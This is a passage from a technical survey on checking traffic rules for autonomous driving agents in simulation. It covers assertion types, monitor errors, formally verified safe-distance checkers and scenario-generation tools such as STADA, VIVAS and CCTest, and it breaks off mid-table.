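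The loop handles rules that concern a single cycle, but some driving rules depend on what happened several seconds earlier or require something to happen several seconds later. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, sort checkable rules into four types. All except invariants depend on a reference point, which is a step in the trace that meets some condition, such as a car crossing a lane boundary.

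| Type | When the condition must hold | Example for car-following |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every step | The state is recoverable |
| Execution condition | At the reference point | When the ego vehicle enters a lane, the gap ahead exceeds the RSS distance |
| Pre-condition | In the steps before the reference point | When the ego vehicle comes to rest behind a queue, it has been braking for at least three seconds |
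| Post-condition | In the steps after the reference point | After the gap falls below the RSS distance, the ego vehicle brakes within the response time |

In this scheme, a pre-condition is a requirement on the agent's earlier behaviour, so a false pre-condition is a violation. The term can also mean an assumption about the environment or a trigger for a rule. Harper and colleagues handle assumptions and triggers separately, with a pattern from computer hardware testing: under certain environment conditions, if a trigger occurs, an expectation must be met. Without the environment conditions and the trigger, a check can fail when nothing is wrong. For example, a check for smooth braking will fail whenever the car has to accelerate.

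Pre-conditions and post-conditions can concern a period or a moment. For a car leaving a motorway, a temporal pre-condition might require the indicator to have been on throughout the five seconds before the car crossed into the exit lane, which detects late or intermittent signalling. A physical pre-condition might require the indicator to have been on at the last exit sign, which detects a missing signal.

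### From the Highway Code to database queries

Harper and colleagues applied the scheme to the UK Highway Code, which contains several hundred rules and pieces of advice for human road users. They stored each trace in a PostgreSQL database with the PostGIS extension for geometry and wrote the assertions as database queries.

Their first method translates the text directly. The engineer takes one clause, rewrites it as a question about observable behaviour, and turns the question into logic. A single rule may need five to ten assertions. One clause on overtaking tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to pass. The Code doesn't say how close is too close, so the researchers chose the sum of the car's thinking distance and braking distance. The reference points are all the steps at which the car overlaps the centre line of the road. With invented column names, the query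 might be:

```sql
SELECT time_step FROM trace
WHERE ST_Intersects(ego_box, centre_line)
  AND ST_Distance(ego_box, passed_vehicle_box)
      <= thinking_distance + braking_distance;
```

The query returns every step at which the assertion fails. An empty result means either that the car kept its distance or that it never crossed the line, in which case the assertion passed vacuously. Telling these two cases apart requires a second query.

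Some clauses can only be checked with a model of the manoeuvre. To check that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead", Harper and colleagues divided an overtake into pulling out, passing and cutting in, and derived the distance needed to complete all three. Other clauses can't be checked by observing the vehicle. The Code tells drivers not to assume that they can simply follow another overtaking vehicle, but a trace of positions and speeds doesn't record what a driver assumed.

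The researchers then ran two small case studies of overtaking. The first used the driving simulator CARLA and a straight stretch of road in Bristol. A car on a preset path overtook a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. The three runs differed only in where the oncoming car started, and they ended in a safe pass, a near miss of less than a metre and a head-on collision. After each run, the monitor compared the distance to the oncoming car at the start of the overtake with the distance required for each of three driving styles.

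| | Run with a safe pass | Run with a near miss | Run with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to oncoming car | 76.4 m | 58.3 m | 35.6 m |
| Verdict for relaxed style | fail | fail | fail |
| Verdict for nominal style | pass | fail | fail |
| Verdict for aggressive style | pass | pass | fail |

The car's preset path was close to the nominal style, and the nominal check gave the right verdict in all three runs. The aggressive check, which required only 40.02 metres, passed the near miss because it was based on a sharper manoeuvre than the car made. A monitor without access to the agent's intended manoeuvre has to rely on an assumption about it, just as the RSS distance is calculated on the assumption of full acceleration during the response time. The study had three runs and no agent making decisions, so it shows that the queries work but gives little evidence of how well they would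 detect faults in a driving agent.

The second study used public video of a human driver who began to overtake, saw a car emerge from a dip in the road and pulled back. An image classifier located the vehicles in each frame, and the researchers assumed that each was travelling at its speed limit. Three assertions about the oncoming car changed from pass to fail about six seconds into the manoeuvre. (The number is four in the paper's text, but in its table of results the check on the vehicle being passed did not fail.) The verdicts then switched back to "pass" for a few frames, in light rain and while the oncoming car was still small in the picture. A system that used the verdicts to trigger emergency braking would have released the brakes during those frames unless it required several passes in a row.

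Later projects extended this early work. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) applied the four types to left turns at junctions and proposed combining the results with evidence from proofs. *SanDRA* (2025) covers a driving system in which a large language model makes the decisions. Traffic rules are checked in a separate verification step, because a rule in the prompt would work only if the model interpreted it correctly. One of these is the German safe-distance rule, which, with a reaction time of one second, requires 103.4 metres in the running example, the same as the trigger in the loop above.

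### During the drive or afterwards

A monitor can evaluate conditions while the simulator runs or on a stored trace. The second approach is offline monitoring, which *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) defines as checking whether a trace satisfies a temporal-logic formula when the entire trace is available.

Checking during the drive lets the monitor intervene. Harper and colleagues suggest that it could stop a simulation after a serious violation, warn the operator or mark the place in the log. An enforcer always has to check during the drive.

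Checking adds running time. In the slowest configuration that Bombarda and colleagues tested, their enforcer took an average of 6.07 seconds to handle a run with 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision. They consider this negligible, and it is for a single drive, but it was almost a third of the run's total time of 19.78 seconds, which would matter to a team running many thousands of drives.

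With a stored trace, the tester can change the conditions being checked without repeating the drive, for example by evaluating the recoverable-state condition once with comfortable braking and once with the hardest braking available. The monitor can also look ahead in the trace to see whether a required response came in time. However, the tester has to run the simulation again to see what an enforcer would have achieved, because changing one action could change every later state.

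### Verdicts on unfinished drives

Ten seconds into a 40-second run, a monitor can't yet determine whether the gap will remain long enough until the end. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes monitors that return "true", "false" or, in cases like this, "unknown".

How soon a verdict becomes final depends on the form of the requirement. If a condition must always hold, the check fails at the first violation but can pass only at the end of the run. If something must happen eventually, such as the car reaching its stopping place, the check passes as soon as it happens and can fail only at the end of the run. A requirement with a deadline remains undecided until the agent responds or time runs out.

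Some requirements are still undecided when the simulation stops. For example, suppose the gap becomes unsafe 39.5 seconds into the run and the agent has one second to start braking. If the run ends at 40 seconds and the agent has not yet braked, the check cannot determine whether it would have braked in time.

Temporal logics for finite traces avoid this third verdict by convention. Usually, an "always" requirement passes if nothing has violated it by the end of the trace, and an "eventually" requirement fails if the event has not happened by then. The verdict can therefore depend on how the engineer phrased the rule. In this example, "The car eventually brakes, within one second" fails, but "The car never goes more than one second without braking after the gap becomes unsafe" passes. Testers can avoid the problem by running the simulation past the last deadline, or by recording the verdict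 as undecided and leaving it out of the pass rate.

### By how much a condition held

A robustness score, the measure introduced earlier for signal temporal logic, shows how close a drive came to breaking a condition. The monitor can narrow down the final score while the drive is still in progress. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) introduced an interval that contains every final score the unfinished drive could still produce. If the whole interval is above zero, the requirement will pass whatever happens next, and if it is all below zero, the requirement has failed.

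For example, suppose the state must be recoverable at every whole second from 0 to 3. The ego vehicle travels at a constant 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at a constant 25 m/s. The surplus is the gap minus the 73.4 metres that a recoverable state requires.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Surplus (m) | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 26.6 | at most 26.6 | undecided |
| 1 | 95 | 21.6 | at most 21.6 | undecided |
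| 2 | 90 | 16.6 | at most 16.6 | undecided |
| 3 | 85 | 11.6 | 11.6 | pass |

If the lead vehicle had instead braked at 8 m/s² during the last second, the gap would have been 81 metres and the required gap 94.4, giving a score of −13.4 and a fail.

*Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adapts the interval to a logic for tasks with time windows, and its monitors guarantee that the correct score lies inside the interval.

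The score for an "always" requirement is the worst value in the drive, so it can hide later mistakes. If the surplus falls to −13.4 metres early in the drive and to −10 metres in a separate incident later, the second incident does not change the score. A monitor should therefore log the surplus for each cycle as well as the overall score.

### Errors made by the monitor

A monitor that checks the state once a second can miss a violation between checks. Suppose the gap is 86 metres at the same initial speeds, a surplus of 12.6 metres. The agent holds its speed while the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, then accelerates at 6 m/s² for the next half second.

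| Time (s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed to be recoverable (m) | Surplus (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 86.0 | 73.4 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 82.5 | 84.9 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 24 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 2.3 |

The monitor records two passes, although at the half-second mark a crash would have been unavoidable if the lead vehicle had kept braking. In highway-env, the monitor can instead check the condition at each of the 15 simulation steps per second. At 30 m/s, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² can use up about 3 metres of surplus distance in one step, so a margin of that size covers the time between steps.

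*Model-bounded monitoring of hybrid systems* (2021) offers a more general remedy, tested mainly on vehicles driving in convoy. The monitor uses a rough model of how the system can change to work out every state it could have passed through between two samples. It raises an alert if any of these states is unsafe, so a drive without alerts is guaranteed to have been safe between samples too, provided the model includes everything the vehicles can do. Some alerts will be false because the model may also include motions that never occurred, but each new sample resets the accumulated error.

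Errors also arise when the monitor has no data on the lead vehicle. The enforcer built by Bombarda and colleagues doesn't act when the observation contains no vehicle ahead in the same lane. In their multi-lane tests with the adversarial agent, one of 50 enforced runs at one decision per second ended in a crash. The researchers traced it to the limit of four observed vehicles, because the car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane had entered the observation too late. They saw no crashes in 100 runs at two decisions per second, though they accept that rare failures may still occur.

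A monitor in a simulator can avoid this blind spot by reading the positions of all vehicles directly from the simulator. It is useful to evaluate the conditions on both this full state and the agent's observation, because the full state shows whether the situation was safe and the observation shows whether the agent responded correctly to what it received. If the rule applies in the full state but not in the observation, the fault is probably in the sensing.

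Delayed data also make a situation look safer than it is. If the readings are 0.2 seconds old, an ego vehicle moving at a constant 30 m/s has travelled 6 metres since they were taken. If the lead vehicle has been braking fully in that time, the true surplus is 6 metres smaller than the monitor calculates.

Measurement errors have a similar effect, and errors in speed can matter more than errors in distance. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 31 m/s but the sensor reads 30, the monitor underestimates its stopping distance by 7.6 metres. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes monitors that allow for a known maximum error. If each reading can be wrong by up to Δ, the change between two readings can be wrong by up to 2Δ, so the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of that size. It will detect a large deviation in a single step, but deviations too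 small to exceed the limit can add up over many steps.

Even with perfect data, rounding can change the result of a check when a value is exactly at its limit. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the assumed limit, and the simulator subtracts 8/15 m/s from its speed in each of 15 steps. In double-precision arithmetic, a speed of 25 m/s falls to 16.999999999999975 instead of 17. The lead vehicle then appears to have braked slightly harder than the limit, so the monitor records a broken assumption and doesn't count a real mistake by the agent. Allowing a tolerance of 0.001 m/s when checking the assumption prevents this. When checking the gap, any tolerance should make the required distance longer, so that rounding can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation.

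### Monitors proved correct in Isabelle/HOL

The formula in the monitor may be wrong. One way to rule this out is to prove the formula correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) did this with Isabelle/HOL in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but gives no formula for that distance.

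They modelled two vehicles that brake at constant rates until they stop, and defined a collision as any moment at which their positions coincide. From this definition they derived the following checker, where b and B are now the rates at which the ego and lead vehicles actually brake:

```
if gap > v²/(2b):
    safe
else if b > B and v > u and the ego vehicle stops first:
    safe exactly when gap > (v − u)² / (2·(b − B))
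else:
    safe exactly when gap > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)
```

In the first case, the ego vehicle stops before reaching the lead vehicle's initial position. The last case uses the familiar comparison of stopping points. The middle case applies when that comparison fails because the ego vehicle's stopping point is behind the lead vehicle's, but the two would collide on the way. In the earlier example of such a collision, comparing stopping points suggested that a 10-metre gap was enough, but the checker correctly requires more than 12.5 metres.

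Rizaldi and colleagues proved the checker sound and complete, meaning that it returns "safe" exactly when no collision occurs in the model. Isabelle then generated the program code from the verified definitions, which removes the risk of a typing error in copying them by hand. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proofs under the same title in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of machine-checked mathematics.

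Proofs about real numbers don't automatically cover a computer's rounded arithmetic, so the 2016 paper compares ways of calculating. One version uses exact fractions. Another uses intervals, which keep a lower and an upper bound at every step to account for rounding and measurement error. The researchers ran these versions on 3.9 million data points from real traffic on US Highway 101.

| Version | Share of data points found safe | Time (s) |
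|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | 99.74% | 169 |
| Intervals, input uncertainty 1/128 | 99.05% | 353 |
| Intervals, input uncertainty 1/32 | 97.48% | 324 |
| Intervals, input uncertainty 1/8 | 90.92% | 324 |

The fall from 99.74% to 90.92% reflects inconclusive results, not less safe driving. When the interval version doesn't return "safe", the true values may lie on either side of the threshold. A negative result from the exact version means that the vehicles would have collided if both had braked fully at that moment. The high percentages depend on an assumed reaction time of zero, which is unrealistic for the human drivers in the data. At 30 m/s, a one-second reaction time would add 30 metres to the distance in the last case of the checker.

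In a second paper, *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) added a reaction time during which the ego vehicle holds its speed, and again proved the checker sound and complete. They also generated code to evaluate German overtaking rules on recorded traces. In their worked example, a planned overtake kept a safe distance throughout but broke the rule to return to the right lane as soon as possible. That example used ordinary floating-point numbers, so the proof did not cover rounding errors.

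These proofs concern the safe-distance formula, while a related method derives the monitor automatically from a proof about the controller. With either method, the verified code still needs correct input. If the surrounding program passes it the distance between vehicle centres instead of the gap between the vehicles, the code will calculate correctly from a gap that is 5 metres too long. Testers can find such mistakes by running the whole monitor on a few short traces worked out by hand, including some that should fail.

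## How are simulations steered into the situations a rule covers?

A run tests a rule only if the rule's pre-condition is met during the drive. For example, the rule might be "if the lead vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s², the agent must brake in the next control cycle". If no lead vehicle brakes that hard, every run passes vacuously, even with a correct monitor. A tester who uses highway-env's default traffic can collect thousands of these passes.

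In this invented example, a team tests two agents on the rule in different traffic:

| | Agent A, light traffic | Agent B, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with hard braking ahead | 8 | 400 |
| Runs with a violation | 4 | 20 |
| Pass rate over all runs | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Pass rate over runs with hard braking ahead | 50% | 95% |

A failed half of the eight runs that tested it. It looks like the better agent over all runs because 992 of its passes are vacuous. A report should therefore give the number of runs in which the pre-condition held next to the number of violations. Readers also need that number to see that eight runs are too few for a precise failure rate.

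Published benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined four benchmarks for the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents in the CARLA simulator. In one Leaderboard test, the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can before a junction. Three of the benchmarks omit this test, and the fourth includes it six times. None of the four agents crashed in it. However, the lead vehicle starts 25 metres ahead and drives at 10 m/s, while the agents' measured top speeds were only 4 to 6.5 m/s. The lead vehicle would have been pulling away before it braked, so the test could hardly have caught a late reaction.

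### Choosing the situations

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the traffic situation in advance. They can write a catalogue of situations by hand. The Leaderboard's ten types of difficult situation, for instance, come from a list of 37 pre-crash situations compiled by the US road safety agency NHTSA. Engineers can also rebuild real crashes in the simulator. Both methods can produce situations where a given rule applies, but usually only a few of the possible ones. For example, a rule about short gaps applies whether the ego vehicle closed in or another car cut in, and an agent may handle one case better than the other.

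Random sampling gives more variety. The tester places vehicles at random, or draws their positions and speeds from chosen ranges, and runs many simulations, but most of them may never trigger the rule. A search uses simulations better by scoring each run, for example by the smallest distance between vehicles, and then altering the most dangerous runs to try to produce worse ones.

All these methods create a situation, but the tester still needs a criterion for passing. The Leaderboard scores an agent by multiplying the percentage of the route it completes by a penalty for each incident. The penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so an agent that completes its route with one of each scores 42. The penalty is the same whoever caused the incident. When Li and colleagues inspected 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, they attributed 25 to other vehicles. The agent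 Transfuser ranked second overall, although in one benchmark it had caused 15 accidents while following another vehicle.

Pre-conditions and post-conditions make the criterion more precise, but they don't produce traffic. A rule-based test also needs a scenario that makes the pre-condition true and a monitor that evaluates the post-condition.

### Generating tests from the rule

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, generate the scenarios from the rule itself. Their tool, also called STADA, takes a rule in temporal logic, splits it into a pre-condition and a post-condition, and works out the different ways in which the pre-condition can become true. One of their pre-conditions, based on Virginia's driving laws, concerns car-following. In words, it is:

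```
in one frame:       the other vehicle is moving, and
                    NOT (too close AND same lane AND ego behind)
in the next frame:  the other vehicle is moving, and
                    too close AND same lane AND ego behind
```

The frames are 1/20 of a second apart. A post-condition could then require the agent to restore the gap within a few seconds.

The "NOT" line rules out only the case where all three conditions are true, so it allows seven of the eight true/false combinations. If only "too close" was false, the ego vehicle has closed in on a vehicle in its lane. If only "same lane" was false, one of the vehicles has changed lanes. Saha and colleagues judged four of the seven to be physically possible.

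STADA turns such a pre-condition into simulations in four steps:

1. It splits every "A or B" into three separate cases: only A, only B, and both. For each case it builds a relational graph, in which the nodes are objects such as vehicles and lanes. Each edge carries a relation, such as "behind", and a time, such as "initially", "next" or "eventually". The tester limits the number of objects of each type. STADA discards duplicate graphs and contradictory ones, such as a graph with the same vehicle both ahead of and behind the ego vehicle.
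2. It converts the initial relations into constraints in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. "Near", for example, becomes a distance of 10 to 16 metres. Scenic then places the vehicles on the map.
3. It looks for end points that match the later relations, searching a wider area if it finds none. It then computes several short routes to them and keeps those that lie furthest apart on average.
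4. During the run, it slows down vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up vehicles behind it, in proportion to their distance along the road. The agent drives the ego vehicle and receives only a route.

The last step keeps the vehicles close together, which helps trigger most traffic rules, but it doesn't make a lead vehicle brake hard. To test a rule about hard braking, the tester would have to include the braking in the pre-condition and program the lead vehicle to brake hard.

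Saha and colleagues tested eight rules, plus a relaxed version of one, on two neural-network agents, InterFuser and TransFuser++. STADA made two scenes for each graph and two sets of paths for each scene, which gave 80 simulations per agent for the original eight rules. Two of the three baselines placed vehicles at random, one with the same number as STADA and one with ten times as many. In the third, ScenicNL, a language model wrote Scenic programs from descriptions of the rules.

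Coverage was measured in three ways. The finest measure is the number of distinct configurations (ways of satisfying a pre-condition) that occurred in the simulations. The second is the number of configurations in which exactly one condition changed between the two moments, which helps isolate each condition's effect. The coarsest is the number of rules whose pre-condition became true at least once. The table shows both agents' results where they differ.

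| Method | Distinct configurations (of 15) | One-change configurations (of 13) | Rules reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ScenicNL | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |

STADA reached more than twice the coverage of the best baseline on the finest measure and 75% more on the coarsest. It also matched the best baseline's final coverage with about a sixth of the simulations. The comparison with ScenicNL is less informative because ScenicNL used GPT-4-0613, a 2023 language model, and produced working programs for only three of the eight rules. Saha and colleagues counted the 44 missing simulations as empty.

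Following another car is so common that even random placement reached the car-following rule's pre-condition with both agents. But each random method found only one or two of the four possible configurations, while STADA found all four.

No method produced the situations covered by two of the original rules. One rule required two vehicles to reach a junction in the same frame. When Saha and colleagues relaxed this to "eventually both are at the junction", STADA produced the situation with both agents. The other rule required the ego vehicle to overtake using the opposing lane, which neither agent did. A rule that depends on the agent's own manoeuvre can therefore go untested, however well the tester arranges the traffic.

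Saha and colleagues measured how often the pre-conditions became true but did not report how often the agents then broke the post-conditions. The results therefore show that STADA creates relevant tests, but not how many faults those tests find.

### Failures the agent could have avoided

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks the rule. In car-following, the search varies where the vehicles start and how the lead vehicle moves. It usually treats the agent as a black box, unlike methods that look for counterexamples by analysing the neural network.

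The rule "do not crash" is too easy to falsify, because a slow car can always cut in just ahead of a fast one. A useful counterexample must start from a recoverable state. In the running example, with the agent at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 25 m/s, that means a gap of more than 73.4 metres. A start at 75 metres is a hard but fair test, because if the lead vehicle brakes fully, the agent can avoid a collision only by braking at once. From 150 metres, it can wait about two and a half seconds before braking.

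In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to adaptive cruise control, which follows a slower vehicle at a set distance and otherwise holds a set speed. The rules required a gap of at least 4 metres and a time headway (the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed) of at least 1.7 seconds. Using a simple model of the two vehicles, they computed a set of states from which some controller could always obey these rules, whatever the lead vehicle did within its limits. They started runs inside this set and on its boundary, where few actions are safe.

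One method searched for dangerous lead-vehicle manoeuvres by reversing the roles of the two vehicles and computing the states from which the lead vehicle could force a violation whatever the ego vehicle did. No run started in such a state, but if a mistake by the controller led to one, the lead vehicle would follow the computed strategy to force the violation. Elsewhere, a simpler method pushed the vehicles towards those states.

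One of the systems they tested was an open-source driving package from the start-up Comma AI. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke at least one rule.

| Lead vehicle's behaviour | Starts inside the set | Starts on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 15% | 44% |
| Hardest permitted braking | 29% | 48% |
| Computed strategy | 29% | 48% |
| Moves towards 20 m/s | 43% | 56% |

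The software never crashed the car, but it often followed too closely. Braking by the lead vehicle was not the most effective manoeuvre against it. Full braking is the worst case when the ego vehicle's actions are fixed in advance, but a controller reacts to the lead vehicle. The worst manoeuvre can therefore differ between controllers, which is a reason to search for it instead of testing only full braking.

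The absence of crashes is weak evidence, however, because the model limited the lead vehicle's braking to 0.97 m/s², while the ego vehicle could brake at about 2.9 m/s². No lead vehicle made anything like an emergency stop. Chou and colleagues also warn that their simplified vehicle model may not reflect how the software would perform in a real car.

The researchers compared their method with S-TaLiRo, a general falsification tool, using random search. S-TaLiRo found a violation by the Comma AI software in 68 of 100 attempts, but only 51 of those violations started in the set of states with a known safe response. In the other 17, the software may have had no way to comply. When the researchers restricted S-TaLiRo to starting on that set's boundary, it found violations in 58% of attempts, all of them avoidable. This restriction requires a model of the vehicles for which the set can be computed,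 while S-TaLiRo can search without one.

Later searches for failures in full driving systems had the same problem on a larger scale. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier project that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by the other vehicles. Most such tools fix the other vehicles' movements before the run starts, so a vehicle may drive into the ego vehicle simply because the ego vehicle is not at its predicted position. DynNPC instead chooses the other vehicles' manoeuvres during the run, in response to the ego vehicle. It varies the other settings with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the more promising scenarios.

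Lu and colleagues tested Baidu's driving system, Apollo 8.0, in 12-hour runs. On a straight road, the older tool AV-Fuzzer reported an average of 246 violations, of which Apollo had caused 37 (15%). DynNPC reported 190, but Apollo had caused 153 of them (81%), which made DynNPC the more useful tool despite its lower total.

DynNPC uses fixed distances to keep its tests fair. A vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle may start to brake only if they are at least 30 metres apart. When the vehicles travel at 30 and 25 m/s, with the running example's braking limits, that gap is much too short for a safe response. When both travel at 5 m/s, an agent that reacts after one second needs less than 7 metres, so the test is easy. A threshold that depends on speed, like the recoverable-state condition, would fit both cases. Lu and colleagues accept that some of the collisions DynNPC produces are practically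 unavoidable.

CCTest (critical configuration testing) calculates the distances for each situation. Li and colleagues used it to test InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, four agents that use trained networks to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. In a merging test, one vehicle approaches on the main road from a distance that the tester varies, and another is stationary further along the ego vehicle's route. The ego vehicle can always wait safely. It can also go first safely if it has room to stop behind the stationary vehicle and the approaching vehicle has room to stop behind the ego vehicle.

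These calculations need each agent's braking distance, but a neural network contains no explicit value for it. Li and colleagues measured it by placing an obstacle ahead of the moving car and moving the obstacle farther away until the car stopped in time. They then concentrated the tests around the distance at which going first becomes safe.

A difference of a few metres in the other vehicle's position could determine whether a run ended in a crash. When InterFuser approached the merge at 4 m/s with the other vehicle 7.5 metres from the merging point, it pulled out and the other vehicle hit it in 64 of the 65 runs with at least 40 metres of free road ahead. At 10 metres, no run ended in a crash. Random traffic would rarely place a vehicle within such a narrow range of distances. CCTest found merging crashes for all four agents, whereas the Leaderboard benchmarks had found none for InterFuser,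 Transfuser or LMDrive.

An agent that passes a hard test can still fail an easier one. With the approaching vehicle 15 metres away, InterFuser merged safely in every run when the stationary vehicle was 40 to 200 metres ahead, but one run ended in a crash when it was 240 metres ahead. InterFuser was also driving the approaching vehicle, which failed to stop behind the ego vehicle after the merge, so the failure was in car-following even though the test was meant for merging. Tests also need to be repeated, because CARLA could give an agent different sensor data for the same state. One configuration produced four different outcomes in five runs.

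Tests that concentrate on critical distances can miss simpler faults. InterFuser and MILE did well in tests where the light turned yellow as they approached, because going ahead was usually safe. Further checks showed that both also drove through lights that were already red.

### When the planned situation does not occur

A scenario may not unfold as planned, because the agent's own driving affects it. A monitor therefore has to check whether the planned situation occurred as well as whether the agent obeyed the rule. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, separate the two questions, which gives four possible verdicts:

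| | Rule obeyed | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Planned situation occurred | relevant pass | relevant failure |
| Planned situation did not occur | good run in an unplanned situation | failure in an unplanned situation |

VIVAS generates its scenarios from a formal model of a motorway with the ego vehicle and two other cars. The model divides the road around the ego vehicle into eight cells, such as "ahead in the same lane" or "alongside to the left". A situation is one arrangement of the two cars followed by another. To generate it, VIVAS uses a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours, to test the claim that this sequence can never happen. If the sequence is possible, the model checker returns a counterexample, a second-by-second plan for producing it. VIVAS then converts the plan into instructions for CARLA.

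Two cars, each in one of eight cells at two moments, can produce 4,096 sequences. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of them. They ran each in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, with the other cars level with the ego vehicle, 4 metres behind it or 4 metres ahead, which made 1,728 runs per agent. "Crash" here means that the ego vehicle hit a car in front.

| Agent | Situations reached at least once (of 144) | Runs in which the planned situation occurred | Crashes in all runs | Crashes in runs with the planned situation |
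|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 81 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 610 | 228 | 85 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 18 |

TCP avoided a crash in 98.9% of its runs, the best result by far. But it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, so the planned situation occurred in only 14% of its runs, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs. The crash rate alone would have made it look like the safest driver.

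The choice of runs also changes how the other agents rank. Over all runs, InterFuser crashed slightly more often than TF++ WP Ensemble, a version of TransFuser++ (14.6% against 13.2%). In runs where the planned situation occurred, InterFuser crashed less often (9.9% against 13.9%). Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the agents did not face the same set of situations.

Most crashes happened in runs where the planned situation did not occur in full. A crash can keep the situation from being completed by stopping the cars before they reach their second arrangement, so a tester who counts only completed situations would miss some of the worst failures. The pre-condition of a rule about the agent's response should therefore cover events only up to the moment the agent has to respond.

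Goyal and colleagues trace many of the missed situations to differences between their model and CARLA. In the model, the ego vehicle cruised at a constant speed, but the agents' speeds varied by up to 1 m/s either way. The model also limited acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², while some CARLA vehicles accelerated at 12 m/s² and braked at 15 m/s². The other cars followed fixed instructions, so they could not correct their positions when the ego vehicle was early or late. Goyal and colleagues suggest making these cars respond to the ego vehicle, as the cars in STADA and DynNPC do.

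### What coverage leaves unmeasured

A coverage figure is the share of situations tested from a list the tester chose. VIVAS aimed for 144 of 4,096 sequences, and its list did not include how hard a lead vehicle brakes, so tests could cover the whole list without including an emergency stop.

Runs that count as the same situation can also differ in ways that matter. In the VIVAS tests, TF++ WP Ensemble had 195 of its 228 crashes in the one-third of runs where the other cars started 4 metres behind it, because they then cut in more closely. A single crash-free run from a different starting position would have been enough to mark the same situation as covered. STADA's car-following rule counts a lead vehicle as "moving" whether it keeps a steady speed or brakes fully.

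For car-following, testers can add a finer measure from values the monitor already logs. They can group the control cycles by surplus gap, speed difference and the lead vehicle's braking, then count the cycles in each group. If the lead vehicle never braked harder than 3 m/s² while the surplus was below 10 metres, the report will show an empty group where the rule matters most.

These counts don't show how often such situations arise on a real road. STADA, CCTest and the falsification tools deliberately produce rare and difficult cases, so a 10% failure rate in their tests does not mean that one real drive in ten would fail. Estimating the failure rate on real roads requires enough runs drawn from realistic traffic to include the rare cases.

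## What have runtime checks found in simulated highway driving?

Checks on speeds and gaps find faults even in simulated drives that end safely, which a tester would miss by looking only for collisions. Engineers who test robots had already measured how much they can miss by looking only for software crashes, in which the program stops working. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes tests by a team at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. The team replayed recorded messages through each system, altered individual values and watched for failures. Such tests typically look only for software crashes, but this team also checked invariants, such as speed limits and the minimum frequency of messages.

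In an unmanned ground vehicle that came with a written safety specification, 22 of the 27 bugs were detected only by an invariant check. In four open-source systems, for which the team took the limits from the documentation, 9 of the 34 bugs were detected only this way. The detailed specification may explain the higher share, but a single vehicle is weak evidence for that. The team also found that one robot's arm could hit another part of the machine. The developers did not fix the fault, and the arm later damaged itself beyond repair in use.

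Some of the faults are easy to repeat in a monitor for cars. Several systems broke their speed limits after receiving a negative speed or the special value NaN ("not a number"). A test that only checks whether the speed is above 40 m/s misses both, because −50 is below 40 and "NaN > 40" evaluates to false.

### Crash-free drives with unsafe gaps

The same difference between crashes and broken conditions appears in highway driving. Vu tested agents in highway-env with ProB, a tool for running and checking formal models, and SimB, a simulator built on ProB. In the formal model, each action has a guard (a pre-condition for choosing it) and an expected effect. For example, the agent may accelerate only if no vehicle is less than 40 metres ahead in its path, and its speed should then not fall by more than 0.05 m/s. ProB works out which guards are true, and the agent takes the action it rates highest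 among the actions those guards allow.

The first experiment used a three-lane road and two agents. The base agent had the simulator's default rewards, while the "higher penalty" agent lost twice as much for a collision and gained more for keeping right. Vu ran each agent 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds, with one decision per second. The table gives the share of runs that met each condition throughout.

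| Condition | Base, no shield | Base, shield | Higher penalty, no shield | Higher penalty, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
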